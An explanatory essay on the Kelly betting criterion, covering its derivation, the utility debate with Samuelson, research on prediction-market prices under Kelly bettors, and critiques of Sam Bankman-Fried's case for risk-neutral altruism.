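# The Kelly criterion among forecasters and in the debate over Sam Bankman-Fried's risk neutrality

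## Kelly's 1956 rule and what it maximises

The Kelly criterion is a rule for deciding what share of one's money to stake on a favourable bet. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in 1956 in a paper mostly about communication channels. Blackjack players, racetrack syndicates and some hedge funds later adopted it. Forecasters now use it to size positions in prediction markets, where contracts pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if a stated event happens. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, read the rule as an assumption about how much people value extra money and concluded that altruists should take far more risk than it allows.

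The odds of a bet determine the profit if it wins. A winning $10 stake earns a profit of $10 at even money and $50 at 5 to 1. The expected value of a bet is the average of its possible results, each weighted by its probability. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a $10 bet on heads at even money has an expected profit of 0.6 × $10 − 0.4 × $10, or $2.

A risk-neutral person cares only about the expected amount, not its spread. Few people are risk-neutral about their own savings. Economists describe everyone else with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that a person can rank choices by that number's expected value. Under log utility, which Daniel Bernoulli proposed in 1738, each doubling of wealth is worth the same, whether from a thousand dollars or a million, and losing everything is infinitely bad.

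### The gambler with a private wire

In *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*, Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler who receives baseball results over a private wire before they become common knowledge. The teams are evenly matched, so he can still bet at even money on games whose results he already has. If the wire never errs, he should stake all his money on every game, doubling it each time.

If the wire is noisy and each tip is right only 60% of the time, staking everything still gives the highest expected wealth, because each bet multiplies the expectation by 1.2 and any smaller stake multiplies it by less. After ten bets, the gambler's expected wealth is 6.2 times his starting sum. That average comes entirely from the 0.6% chance that all ten tips are right, which would leave him with 1,024 times his starting sum. In the other 99.4% of cases, at least one tip is wrong and he loses everything.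 If he keeps betting this way indefinitely, he goes broke with probability one.

Kelly had his gambler stake a fixed share f of his current money instead. Each win multiplies his wealth by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, and the order of wins and losses makes no difference. Taking logarithms turns this long product into a sum, and the law of large numbers applies to sums: over many bets the share of wins settles at the win probability p. The growth rate, meaning the average change per bet in the logarithm of wealth over a long run of bets, is then

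g(f) = p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting the derivative to zero gives p/(1 + f) = (1 − p)/(1 − f), so f = 2p − 1. With a 60% chance of winning, that means betting 20% of one's money.

The same steps work for a prediction-market contract. Suppose it costs m, pays $1 if the event happens, and the bettor gives the event a probability p higher than m. A bettor who puts a share f of each dollar into it gets f/m contracts, so a win multiplies wealth by 1 − f + f/m and a loss by 1 − f. The growth rate peaks at

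f = (p − m)/(1 − m),

which is the Kelly fraction. A trader who believes 55% and sees a price of 40 cents should stake 0.15/0.60, a quarter of her money.

Gamblers call this formula "edge over odds", meaning the expected profit per dollar staked divided by the odds. Ben Lynn, in *The Kelly Criterion*, compares the 60% coin with a loaded die that lands on six one time in five and pays 5 to 1. Both have an expected profit of 20 cents per dollar. Under the formula, a gambler stakes 20% of their money on the coin but only 4% on the die, because the die loses much more often.

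What does this have to do with information? Put the Kelly fraction back into the two outcomes and a win multiplies wealth by p/m, a loss by (1 − p)/(1 − m). The growth rate becomes

p ln(p/m) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − m)),

which information theorists call the relative entropy between the bettor's probability and the price. It is zero when the two agree and rises as they move apart. So a bettor whose probability is right earns growth in exact proportion to how much better informed she is than the market, on this particular measure. (A bettor whose probability is wrong earns less, and may lose money steadily.) Kelly's own interest lay here. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, had defined a rate of transmission for noisy channels, but its meaning rested on a theorem about clever encoding. Kelly showed that the gambler's best growth rate, with logarithms to base two, equals Shannon's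 rate even though nobody encodes anything. A perfect wire carries one bit per game, and one that is right 60% of the time carries 0.029 bits.

Kelly pointed out the surprising consequence that a gambler can ignore the posted odds if the bookmaker takes no cut. In a market where Yes and No together cost $1, he can spend a share p of his money on Yes, where p is his probability of Yes, and the rest on No. Each pair of Yes and No contracts pays $1 whatever happens, so it is equivalent to cash, and the contracts left over are exactly the Kelly stake.

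### Betting less than Kelly, and more

Fractional Kelly means staking a fixed part of the Kelly fraction, such as a half or a quarter. (It amounts to moving one's probability part of the way towards the market price before applying the full rule.) For a bettor who starts with $1 and makes 100 bets at even money on the 60% coin, the figures come out like this:

| Stake each time | Growth rate per bet | Median wealth after 100 bets | Expected wealth after 100 bets |
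|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (half Kelly) | 0.0150 | $4.50 | $7.24 |
| 20% (Kelly) | 0.0201 | $7.49 | $50.50 |
| 30% | 0.0147 | $4.37 | $339 |
| 40% (double Kelly) | −0.0024 | $0.78 | $2,200 |
| 100% | minus infinity | $0 | $83 million |

Betting half the Kelly stake, or 10% of wealth on this coin, reduces growth by only a quarter. Staking 30%, which is too high by the same ten percentage points, reduces growth by about as much, but it also makes the swings in the logarithm of wealth about three times as large as at 10%, with no long-run benefit. An underbettor can do no worse than not bet at all, which leaves her wealth unchanged, whereas a bettor who stakes more than about 39% will see her wealth shrink towards zero in the long run, even though every bet is favourable.

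People get this wrong in practice. Lynn reports an experiment in which Victor Haghani and Richard Dewey gave 61 people trained in finance or quantitative subjects $25 each and half an hour to bet on this 60% coin, with winnings capped at $250. By Lynn's account, about 95% of Kelly bettors would have reached the cap, but only 21% of the players did, and 28% went bust.

Ziemba (2016) advocates the Kelly method but calls its short-term behaviour very risky. His paper, *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, gives results from a simulation of 700 successive bets, each with a 14% edge, repeated a thousand times from a start of $1,000. The full Kelly bettor finished with a median of $17,269, against $8,043 for half Kelly, and made more than a hundredfold gain in 166 runs, against one for half Kelly. But full Kelly made a profit in only 870 runs, against 954 for half Kelly, and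 its worst run ended with $18, against $145 for half Kelly.

### Does the rule assume log utility?

Kelly's gambler maximises the expected logarithm of his wealth at every bet, as a person with log utility would. But Kelly wrote that the gambler's reason had "nothing to do with the value function which he attached to his money". The reason was that logarithms add up over repeated bets and the law of large numbers applies to them. In Kelly's contrasting example, the gambler's wife lets him bet one dollar a week but forbids him to reinvest the winnings. Because nothing compounds, he should put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return.

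Kelly showed that in a game without end, a gambler who follows his rule will, with probability one, get ahead of anyone who stakes a different fixed share, and stay ahead. He left open whether a strategy with varying stakes could do better. He also granted that if the game ends after a set number of bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values a fortune against being broke.

In *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* (1961), the statistician Leo Breiman extended Kelly's result to strategies whose stakes change with the history of the game. He proved that, as a target level of wealth grows, no strategy has a shorter expected time to reach it than the Kelly strategy, which maximises expected log wealth. He also proved that, against any strategy that does not come to resemble it, the ratio of the Kelly bettor's wealth to the rival's goes to infinity with probability one. A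 different strategy is best when both the number of bets and the target are fixed. Breiman worked it out for coin tossing, where the player uses the early bets to get into a good position and then aims for particular levels of wealth as the last tosses approach. He wrote that how much to bet depends on "what our goal utility is".

In *The “Fallacy” of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971), the economist Paul Samuelson accepted that the log maximiser is "virtually certain" to end up richer over a long sequence. But he rejected what he called the false corollary, which he thought less careful writers had drawn, that the strategy is therefore best, or nearly best, for everybody who plays long enough. His counterexample was the family of utility functions proportional to x^γ/γ, where x is wealth and γ is any number except zero. For people with these utility functions, the Kelly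 stake is wrong however long they play, and it never becomes a good approximation to the right one.

With the 60% coin, a bettor whose utility is the square root of wealth is bolder than a log bettor and does best staking about 38% of her wealth. The growth rate at that stake is barely above zero, so in the long run she almost surely falls behind a Kelly bettor. Yet her expected utility after 100 bets is 7.1, and switching to Kelly would cut it to 4.4. The gap widens with more bets. A more cautious bettor, whose utility is −1/x where x is wealth, does best staking about 10%, close to half Kelly. Full Kelly leaves his expected utility exactly where it started, however many bets he makes, so he does no better by that measure than if he never bet, even though the rule almost surely makes him rich in the long run.

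Neither the bold bettor nor the cautious one has made a mistake in arithmetic. "Almost surely ahead" describes how often one strategy beats another, while expected utility also takes into account by how much. Over a long run of multiplied bets, the rare outcomes are large or small enough to matter, however improbable they become. The bold bettor is drawn to the rare winning streaks, and the cautious one fears the rare losing streaks. Breiman's theorem doesn't require either to change strategy, because it concerns what happens with probability one and both bettors care about the improbable outcomes it leaves out.

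Full Kelly's long-run advantage can also take many bets to appear. On this coin, a half-Kelly bettor is still ahead of a full-Kelly bettor about 30% of the time after 100 bets and about 6% after 1,000. *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* argues more generally that the wait is moderate when risk is low and very long for things like business ventures and undiversified speculation.

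Samuelson returned to the subject in 1979 with *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*, written in words of one syllable. In its opening sentence he fully concedes the almost-sure result, that the log maximiser "will, with odds that go to one as N soars, beat me". He did not consider this a reason to give up his own tastes for risk.

Ziemba concedes nearly all of this, and reports a colleague's guess that Samuelson's real target was a stray claim by another economist, Henry Latané. Kelly and Breiman had not made the claim Samuelson attacked. *Response to Paul A Samuelson letters and papers* (Ziemba, 2013) quotes a way to reconcile the two sides from Harry Markowitz, the founder of modern portfolio theory. Samuelson is right if a person's utility depends on final wealth and the utility function stays the same as the game gets longer, while Kelly's rule is optimal in the limit if utility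 depends on the growth rate achieved. That is correct, but it mostly shifts the disagreement to why a person should care about a growth rate instead of what the money will buy. Samuelson had already called a criterion of this kind arbitrary.

### The 2021 exchange on LessWrong

The same dispute resumed in early 2021 on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and artificial intelligence, when a user called SimonM posted *Kelly isn’t (just) about logarithmic utility*. He added the "(just)" after publication. He complained that people recite the formula and talk about utility, when the useful idea is compounding. A stock that is equally likely to gain 50% or lose 40% has a positive expected return, yet one gain and one loss together leave an investor with 90% of her money. If she keeps only a tenth of her wealth in the stock and rebalances, the same pair leaves her 0.8% up. SimonM listed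 properties of Kelly that do not mention utility, including the fastest long-run growth and the shortest time to a distant target. He also said that any other strategy can beat Kelly at most half the time. Without qualification, that is false for a single toss of the coin that lands heads 60% of the time, because someone who stakes 21% of her wealth on heads beats the Kelly bettor, who stakes 20%, 60% of the time.

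In the comments, John Wentworth wrote that repeated bets must also be independent, and their returns must multiply, for Kelly to be optimal. Many high-frequency traders find opportunities of limited size and could not bet twice as much if they had twice the money, so Kelly is not optimal for them, much as it is not for the man with a dollar a week.

Abram Demski, a researcher who works on the theory of rational agents, replied on 1 March with *Kelly is (just) about logarithmic utility*. He mainly wanted to correct a mistake he thought most readers make, which is to go from "Kelly maximises the growth rate" to "Kelly maximises expected wealth". On a coin that wins 80% of the time, staking everything multiplies expected wealth by 1.6 per toss, while the Kelly stake of 60% multiplies it by 1.36. These averages already include the risk of ruin, and repeating the bet increases the difference.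 A person who finds the all-in strategy crazy over a hundred tosses has therefore learned that her preferences are not linear in money. Demski thinks people who argue from repeated bets tacitly assume that we care about typical outcomes, whereas standard decision theory averages over all outcomes.

The best objection Demski faced came from a commenter who pointed out that, given enough bets, Kelly comes out ahead at any given percentile, such as the 2nd or the 98th, and not just at the median. Demski agreed that this would be decisive if it held exactly, since everybody who prefers more money to less would then choose Kelly, whatever the shape of their utility function. But it holds only in the limit. After any finite number of bets, there is a small probability that every bet has won, and in that case the all-in bettor is far ahead. This is Samuelson's point again, and I can't see anything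 in the exchange that answers it.

SimonM and Demski ended up with similar views. SimonM said that both of his titles had been clickbait, and that he would now recommend Kelly as a simple rule that has several attractive properties and is easy to adjust for anyone who finds it too aggressive. Demski still held that the best reasons for using it depend on the claim that utility is roughly logarithmic in money. Another user took up his challenge to find an argument that doesn't need that claim. *A non-logarithmic argument for Kelly* reaches the rule by taking two limits in a particular order, and the user notes that the same reasoning leads to staking everything if the order is reversed.

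## Whether Kelly bettors make market prices reflect beliefs, from 2004

Some people take a prediction-market price of 70 cents to mean that the traders, on average, give the event a 70% chance. Others take it to mean that events trading at 70 cents happen about 70% of the time. The first can be true without the second, because traders can be wrong on average. Kelly betting mainly supports the first reading, because if every trader follows Kelly's rule, the price equals their mean belief, weighted by wealth.

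### Manski's challenge

In *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2005), the economist Charles Manski asked what justifies treating a price as a probability. He circulated a first draft in March 2004, and a journal published the paper in 2006. He assumed that traders are risk-neutral, have limited budgets and ignore the effect of their own orders on the price. Such a trader puts her whole budget on Yes if her probability is above the price, and on No if it is below.

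At a price of m, a dollar buys 1/m Yes contracts or 1/(1 − m) No contracts. Every Yes contract needs a matching No contract, so the market balances when the share of money on Yes equals m. A price of 70 cents therefore means that 70% of the money belongs to people who think the chance is above 70%, regardless of how far above.

This means the price only loosely constrains the mean belief. At a price of 50 cents, half the money might belong to people who are certain of Yes and half to people just under 50%, for a mean belief of nearly 75%. Or half might belong to people certain of No and half to people just over 50%, for a mean of about 25%. At a price of m, the mean can lie anywhere between m² and 2m − m². This range is widest at 50 cents and narrow when the price is close to 0 or $1 (a price of 95 cents puts the mean between 90.25% and 99.75%). It doesn't help if traders move their beliefs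 part of the way towards the price, because nobody changes sides and the price stays the same.

Manski noted that in 1977 Mukhtar Ali had derived the same condition for two-horse races. Ali offered it as a possible explanation of the favourite-longshot bias, in which favourites win more often than their prices imply and longshots win less often.

### The price under log utility

Two replies had appeared in draft by the end of 2004. Gjerstad (2004), in *Risk Aversion, Beliefs, and Prediction Market Equilibrium*, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, gave the traders some aversion to risk. With log utility, a trader with wealth w and belief p wants

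w(p − m) / (m(1 − m))

At market price m, a Kelly bettor with wealth w who believes an event has probability p buys w(p − m)/(m(1 − m)) Yes contracts that each pay $1 if it happens, where a negative number means No contracts. The order is proportional to the gap between belief and price, so a trader whose belief is 20 points above the price buys twice as many contracts as an equally rich trader whose belief is 10 points above it. The orders cancel out when m is the wealth-weighted mean of the traders' beliefs. If rich and poor traders hold similar beliefs, that is also the unweighted average.

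In an example market with two traders, A has $75 and believes the event has an 80% chance, while B has $25 and believes it has a 40% chance. If both bet according to the Kelly criterion, the price is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4, or 70 cents. A stakes a third of her money, which buys 35.7 Yes contracts, and B stakes $10.71, which buys 35.7 No contracts. If both are risk-neutral, the price is 75 cents, because A owns 75% of the money and is still willing to buy at that price.

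If B's belief drops to 10%, the Kelly price falls to 62.5 cents. The risk-neutral price stays the same because B was already betting everything on No.

*Condorcet Markets* (Airiau, Dupuis and Grossi, 2023) proves both pricing results for a finite group of traders with equal funds, and compares the markets with elections. In their model, a risk-neutral market favours the side that a simple majority of traders thinks more likely, while a Kelly market matches a vote that gives more weight to more accurate traders.

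Most people are neither risk-neutral nor exact Kelly bettors, so it matters how far prices differ from the mean belief when traders have other attitudes to risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz calculated prices for several utility functions. When beliefs were spread evenly over a range of ten percentage points, the price was typically within one percentage point of the mean belief, though the gap was larger for risk-neutral traders. Wider disagreement also increased the gap. Traders who took more risk than Kelly bettors generally moved the price towards 50 cents, while more cautious traders moved it away.

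Gjerstad proved that pattern for most levels of risk aversion when beliefs are symmetric about their mean. He also found that, for levels of risk aversion estimated in an earlier study, the price was within 0.8 cents of the mean in a set of examples where beliefs had a single peak. His result suggests that the favourite-longshot bias could also come from traders who dislike risk, but less than a log bettor does.

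Wolfers and Zitzewitz also applied their analysis to the 2004 US presidential election. On the eve of the vote, a contract on George W. Bush's re-election cost 55 cents, and polls suggested that 62% of the public thought he was more likely to win than John Kerry. Assuming that traders' beliefs resembled the public's, they worked out which distributions of belief would fit both numbers. The implied mean belief ranged from 54.2% to 58.6%, depending on the utility function and the assumed shape of the distribution, and was exactly 55% under log utility. These estimates are reassuringly close to the price, but this was an easy case because the errors tend to be small for prices near 50 cents.

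Wolfers and Zitzewitz had richer data from a football forecasting contest with about 1,320 entrants per game. Market prices were further from 50 cents than the entrants' mean belief, which is consistent with traders being much more cautious than Kelly bettors. But the entrants did not set the prices, and Wolfers and Zitzewitz had excluded about 40% of entrants for giving probabilities of 0 or 100% too often.

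### Why only log utility works exactly

He and Treich (2012) showed in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Prediction Market Accuracy* that if traders have equal wealth and the same utility function, log utility is the only one that makes the price equal the mean belief for every spread of beliefs. With any other utility function, a trader's demand is a curved function of their belief, so the price depends on how widely traders disagree as well as on their average belief. The exception is when beliefs are symmetric about 50%. Every risk-averse utility function then makes the price equal the mean belief, provided only one price balances the market.

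The result has limits even among log bettors. If wealth is correlated with belief, the price differs from the traders' unweighted average belief. A and B's beliefs average 60%, but the price is 70 cents because the optimist is richer. Outside stakes in the event can also move the price. Suppose every trader has $100 and stands to gain another $50 if the event happens, and their average belief is 50%. They will want to insure against the event not happening by buying No, which lowers the price to 40 cents under He and Treich's formula. The price of a contract that pays a varying amount, such as a dollar per seat won, can also differ from the mean forecast.

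Meister (2024) goes much further in *Application of the Kelly Criterion to Prediction Markets*, claiming that prices and wealth-weighted mean beliefs can differ widely among log bettors with no outside interests. This claim rests on an error. In his main example, one trader has $1 and is certain of No. If the other trader gives Yes an 80% chance and the price of Yes is 40 cents, his equations give the second trader $1.50 and a mean belief of 48%. But the orders don't match. The certain trader can afford only 1.67 No contracts at 60 cents each, while a Kelly bettor with $1.50 would want 2.5 Yes contracts. Meister entered the certain trader's position as −1, but his own formula gives −m/(1 − m), where m is the price. With the correct figure, the second trader has $1 and the mean belief is 40%, equal to the price.

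He also says, incorrectly, that if everybody is certain of Yes or No, the slightest imbalance sends the price to zero or one. With $51 on Yes and $49 on No, the price is 51 cents.

### How wealth moves between traders

The discussion so far covers one round of betting. *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) tracks bettors' wealth over many rounds. The multipliers given earlier, p/m after a Yes and (1 − p)/(1 − m) after a No, apply to Kelly bettors on either side. In the example above, if the outcome is Yes, A goes from $75 to $85.71 and B from $25 to $14.29. If it is No, they end up with $50 each.

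Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence, would give the same numbers to an observer who started out 75% confident that A's model of the world was right and 25% confident in B's. After a Yes, the observer would be 85.7% confident in A's model. If the traders then bet on another event of the same kind, the price would move to 74.3 cents, matching the observer's new forecast, even though neither trader had changed her beliefs.

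The same algebra limits how badly the market can do. Log loss is the log score with its sign reversed, added up over all the rounds, so lower is better. A trader who starts with a share w of the money ends with w × e^(L − Lᵢ), where L is the market's log loss and Lᵢ is hers. She can't end up with more than all the money, so

L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/w).

B starts with a quarter of the money, so the market's total log loss can exceed his by at most ln 4, or about 1.39, however many rounds there are. The bound holds for any sequence of outcomes, even one chosen by an adversary. But it only compares the market with its best trader, who may still forecast badly.

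The same result holds for questions with more than two possible outcomes. A log bettor can still divide all her money according to her probabilities, and each price is again the wealth-weighted mean of the traders' probabilities. The argument extends to a continuous range of outcomes, such as where a dart lands on a board. It also holds if the traders learn only which region the dart hit, as long as each contract then pays its market value given that news.

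Beygelzimer and colleagues also worked out the price when traders bet fractional Kelly. A trader who stakes a fraction λ of the Kelly fraction acts, as noted earlier, on a belief moved towards the price:

p′ = λp + (1 − λ)m.

A half-Kelly bettor bets as if she trusted the market price as much as her own estimate. In a market of fractional Kelly bettors, each trader's belief affects the price in proportion to her wealth multiplied by λ, the fraction of the full Kelly bet she makes. If A bets half Kelly and B bets full Kelly, A's belief counts as though she had $37.50 instead of $75, and the price falls from 70 to 64 cents.

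In one simulation, 100 traders started with equal wealth and random fixed beliefs, then bet for 150 rounds on an event with a true probability of 50%. When they bet the full Kelly amount, the price closely tracked the share of rounds in which the event had happened. After the event had happened in ten of the first 15 rounds, the richest traders were those who believed its probability was about two-thirds, and the whole distribution of wealth matched what Bayes' rule predicts.

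When everyone staked a fifth of the Kelly fraction instead, wealth stayed more spread out and the price kept fluctuating. The price behaved like an average of past outcomes that favours recent rounds. Each round counted 4% less than the one after it, so an outcome from 17 rounds earlier had half the weight of the latest.

### When the best trader is wrong

That simulation had traders at nearly every level of belief, so somebody was always close to the truth. In *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds* (2014), Kets, Pennock and colleagues examined markets where no trader is close to the truth. They proved that if everyone bets full Kelly on a repeated event and never revises their beliefs, the trader with the lowest expected log loss eventually holds all the wealth, and the price settles at that trader's belief.

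In their main example, one trader thinks an event has a 30% chance, the other thinks 80%, and the true chance is 60%. The second trader ends up with nearly all the money, so the price approaches 80 cents. That is a poor forecast, with an expected log loss of 0.78 per round, against 0.69 for always forecasting 50%. The market still does nearly as well as its best trader, as guaranteed.

In simulations where both traders staked only 1% of the Kelly fraction, both survived and the long-run average price was 60 cents. Small stakes leave the less accurate trader with enough money to keep pulling the price back. Kets and colleagues saw the same pattern over a wide range of fractions, but they only conjectured the limiting result. That result also requires the true probability to lie between the traders' lowest and highest beliefs. With full Kelly betting, the price adjusts to evidence faster but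 can settle on a single wrong belief.

### Price-taking and learning from prices

The assumption that traders take prices as given is false when one trader holds most of the money. If B took prices as given and A knew how B would respond to each price, A would do best to buy only about 19 contracts, at 59 cents instead of 70. The price would then be well below the wealth-weighted mean belief, even though A has log utility. Some trades in these markets are large. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (Le, 2026) reports that 0.15% of trades on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange, account for about 15% of the contracts traded. However, large trades in a deep market may hardly move the price, so this figure alone doesn't show how far the assumption fails.

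If all traders were fully rational and knew that the others were too, each would learn from the price, treating it as at least as accurate as her own estimate, and would have no reason to bet. People do bet, and many would do better to defer more to the price. In an online contest that Beygelzimer and colleagues cite, the plain average of the forecasts beat 99.7% of the participants.

If every Kelly bettor defers partly to the price, moving the same fraction of the way towards it, the price doesn't change. If some move further than others, the price still equals the wealth-weighted mean of the beliefs they end up with, but no longer the mean of their beliefs before they looked at it. For example, when A bets half Kelly, she acts as if she believed 72%, and the price is 0.75 × 0.72 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.64.

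Markets also include people who don't bet Kelly. In simulations by Beygelzimer and colleagues, wealth still shifted among the Kelly bettors according to Bayes' rule. But a Kelly bettor's wealth can grow faster than that of a better forecaster who sizes bets badly, which can make the price less accurate.

### How well real prices match outcomes

Evidence from real markets mostly concerns the other claim, that prices match how often events happen. Le analysed 353 million trades up to the end of 2025 on Kalshi and the blockchain-based exchange Polymarket. Sports prices on Kalshi were close to accurate in the last two days before an event was decided, and so were crypto prices in the last day. Political prices were too close to 50 cents. A political contract at 70 cents a week before it paid out corresponded to roughly an 83% chance. Short-term weather prices were too far from 50 cents.

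Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, studied 588 million Polymarket trades up to March 2026. Contracts bought below 10 cents paid out 0.23 percentage points less often than their prices implied, and contracts bought at 90 cents or more paid out 0.82 points more often. These errors are small, but the contracts bought below 10 cents lost 19 cents per dollar spent, because 0.23 points was a large part of their average price of little more than a cent.

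Even that loss is uncertain, with a 95% interval from a 47% loss to an 8% gain, and it depends on how the contracts are weighted. Giving each contract equal weight reduces the loss to 6.3%, while giving each group of related contracts equal weight turns it into a gain of 4.1%. Longshots lost money in politics and crypto but not in sports. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) also warns that pooling categories and time horizons can hide errors that run in opposite directions. Knowing that prediction markets are accurate to within a point on average is therefore not much use for judging a particular price.

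The theory gives some reason to hope that money ends up with the better forecasters. The evidence on this is mixed. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe cite work by Gómez-Cram and colleagues that identifies a small group of persistently skilled Polymarket traders, whose trades tend to come before more accurate prices. But in Kalshi's political markets, Le found that trades of more than 100 contracts took place at prices squeezed further towards 50 cents than single-contract trades did. On Polymarket that difference was not robust. (A large trade need not come from a rich trader, so neither result tests the Bayesian account directly.)

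None of these studies of prices recorded what the traders believed, so they can't show whether prices equal mean beliefs. With the political gap, for example, the traders' mean belief may have been 83% while the price was 70 cents. Ordinary differences in risk aversion would be unlikely to explain that difference, since Gjerstad's and Wolfers and Zitzewitz's calculations usually give gaps of a point or so. Near-risk-neutral traders who disagreed sharply could produce it, because Manski's bounds on the mean belief at a price of 70 cents run from 49% to 91%. But the traders may instead all have been perfect Kelly bettors who believed, on average, that the chance was 70%.

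## Bankman-Fried's case for risk-neutral altruism, 2020 to 2022, and the replies

Sam Bankman-Fried studied physics at MIT and worked as a trader before founding the trading firm Alameda Research and then, in 2019, the exchange FTX, which made him a multibillionaire in his twenties. He said he went into business to earn money to give away, an idea popular in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways to do good.

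### The thread of December 2020

On 10 December 2020 Bankman-Fried posted a Twitter thread called "Better is Bigger", which Haghani and White (2022) excerpt in *A Missing Piece of the SBF Puzzle*. He imagined having $100,000 and a single chance at a bet that wins 10% of the time and pays 10,000 times the stake. He wrote that the Kelly criterion called for staking only $10,000, but that he would stake more like $50,000.

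He reasoned that Kelly assumes log utility, whereas his own utility was "closer to linear" because he would give the extra money away. Malaria kills about 400,000 people a year, and at roughly $5,000 to save a life, preventing those deaths would cost $2 billion a year. Other diseases, global warming, nuclear weapons and animal welfare would bring the total into the trillions. He concluded that a donor with wealth W should maximise the expected value of log(W + $1 trillion), which is very similar to maximising the expected value of W when W is far below $1 trillion.

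The approximation is sound. When added to $1 trillion, a donor's second $20 billion is worth 98% as much as the first. His Kelly figure is also right, at $9,991 before rounding. But he added that someone who kept staking much more than $10,000 at a time would "probably blow out", and whether that is right depends on what he meant. If the bettor stakes a fixed share of current wealth, the growth rate is about 0.60 per bet at the Kelly stake and still 0.23 at half of wealth. It turns negative only above about 62%. One win in ten bets, the most likely result, would multiply a Kelly bettor's money by 388 and the money of someone staking half by 9.8. If he meant fixed dollar amounts, he was right, because a bettor who stakes a flat $20,000 has a 59% chance of losing the first five bets and all her money.

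With a utility function of log(W + $1 trillion), the best stake is the whole $100,000, not $50,000. Bankman-Fried's reason for holding some back was that a person who loses everything can never bet again. That isn't enough for someone with linear utility, because if later bets can take any amount of money, a winner can put the winnings into them, and staking everything now still gives the highest expected total. Holding back $50,000 makes sense only if those dollars are worth, on average, about 1,100 times as much as the dollars between half a billion and a billion. That could be true if later opportunities were about as lucrative as this one and too small to absorb the winnings. Bankman-Fried may well have believed that, but he didn't say so.

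### The interviews of 2022

The thread had been about money. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, a conversation recorded in January 2022 and released in March, the economist Tyler Cowen (2022) asked whether a Benthamite, someone who wants the greatest total happiness, should be risk-neutral about welfare. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it.

Cowen then proposed a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried wanted to assume that the Earths couldn't interact, since otherwise people might have colonised the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that the offer was real. With those caveats, he accepted the hypothetical. Cowen objected that repeated play would "St. Petersburg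 paradox" everyone into nonexistence. The St. Petersburg paradox is an eighteenth-century puzzle about a coin game that has an infinite expected payout but that hardly anyone would pay much to enter. Bankman-Fried replied that repeated play might instead lead to "an enormously valuable existence".

After 100 rounds, the expected value is 7.2 times its starting value, and the chance that anything survives is about 6 in 10^30. In the same interview, Bankman-Fried admitted to some doubts about expected value when the amounts of happiness are infinite, a case he thought nobody had a good account of. He had no such doubts about very large finite amounts.

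In April 2022, Bankman-Fried appeared on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice. He told the host, Rob Wiblin, that more good is always more good, and that a donor could give away at least $100 billion before risking running out of good things to fund. Wiblin suggested that altruists "kind of want to just be risk neutral", and that gambling $10 billion on an even chance of $20 billion or nothing would be madness for an individual but "not so crazy" for a donor. Bankman-Fried completely agreed. He put the chance that he would end up giving away less than $1 billion at under 10%, and the chance that he would give away more than $50 billion at about even.

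Risk neutrality about welfare is a moral position, but risk neutrality about donated money also depends on the empirical claim that each extra billion does as much good as the one before. Someone who is risk-neutral about lives saved should still be cautious with money if the second billion saves fewer lives than the first. Most of the replies dispute the empirical claim, so they don't bear on the Earth game.

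### Which pool of money counts

Suppose a donor's utility is the logarithm of T, the whole pool of money available for the causes she supports, and that she controls W of it. She should then bet as if the entire pool were hers. On an even-money bet that she wins with probability p, she stakes

(2p − 1) × T,

or all of W if that is less. At 51% this is 2% of the pool. If the pool is $1 trillion, a donor with a $20 billion fortune can stake all of it. If the pool is $46 billion, a plausible figure for the money committed to effective altruism at the time, she can stake only $0.92 billion. To stake the full $20 billion out of that smaller pool, she would need about a 72% chance of winning.

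A LessWrong user who worked through the thread concluded that the choice between a trillion dollars and something like $46 billion depends on how much other people will give, not on the size of the world's problems. A small donor can bet far above the Kelly amount for her own bankroll, because the rest of the pool is still there if she loses, but she should bet more cautiously as she becomes a large part of it. Bankman-Fried seemed to think that donors should become more cautious only when the problems were nearly solved.

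This seems right as a criticism of the formula in the thread, because a trillion dollars of unmet need provides no money to fall back on if the bet fails. Bankman-Fried could reply that governments spend a great deal on global health and climate, and that their money should be counted in the pool. That reply is reasonable for malaria but much weaker for the neglected causes he said he cared about most, where a few donors supplied most of the money.

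He could also reject log utility, which implies that doubling the pool halves the good done by an extra dollar. If a cause could absorb $100 billion at a constant return, the size of the problem would matter after all, and a donor should be close to risk-neutral up to that point. But returns would have to diminish very slowly. Within the family of utility functions that Samuelson used, staking $20 billion of a $46 billion pool on a 51% bet is right only if doubling the pool lowers the value of an extra dollar by about 3%.

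### How fast returns fall

The episode notes for the 80,000 Hours interview compared donating $1 billion for certain with a 10% chance of donating $15 billion, recommended the gamble, and called Bankman-Fried's approach "totally rational". After FTX collapsed, the journalist Matt Yglesias criticised the passage, and Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, retracted most of it. He said he would lean towards the certain $1 billion, because in the niche areas that Bankman-Fried favoured, $15 billion would multiply the available funding by between two and five, and the last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as the first. He would still gamble if the choice were between $1 million for certain and a 10% chance of $15 million, because the larger sum would add less than 1% to the field's resources.

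Wiblin gave no formula, but log utility supports him fairly well. It favours the certain billion if other donors have less than about $11.5 billion for the same causes, and the gamble if they have more. His multiples of two to five imply that the other donors have between $3.75 billion and $15 billion. The threshold falls inside that range, so he was right that one could make a case for either option.

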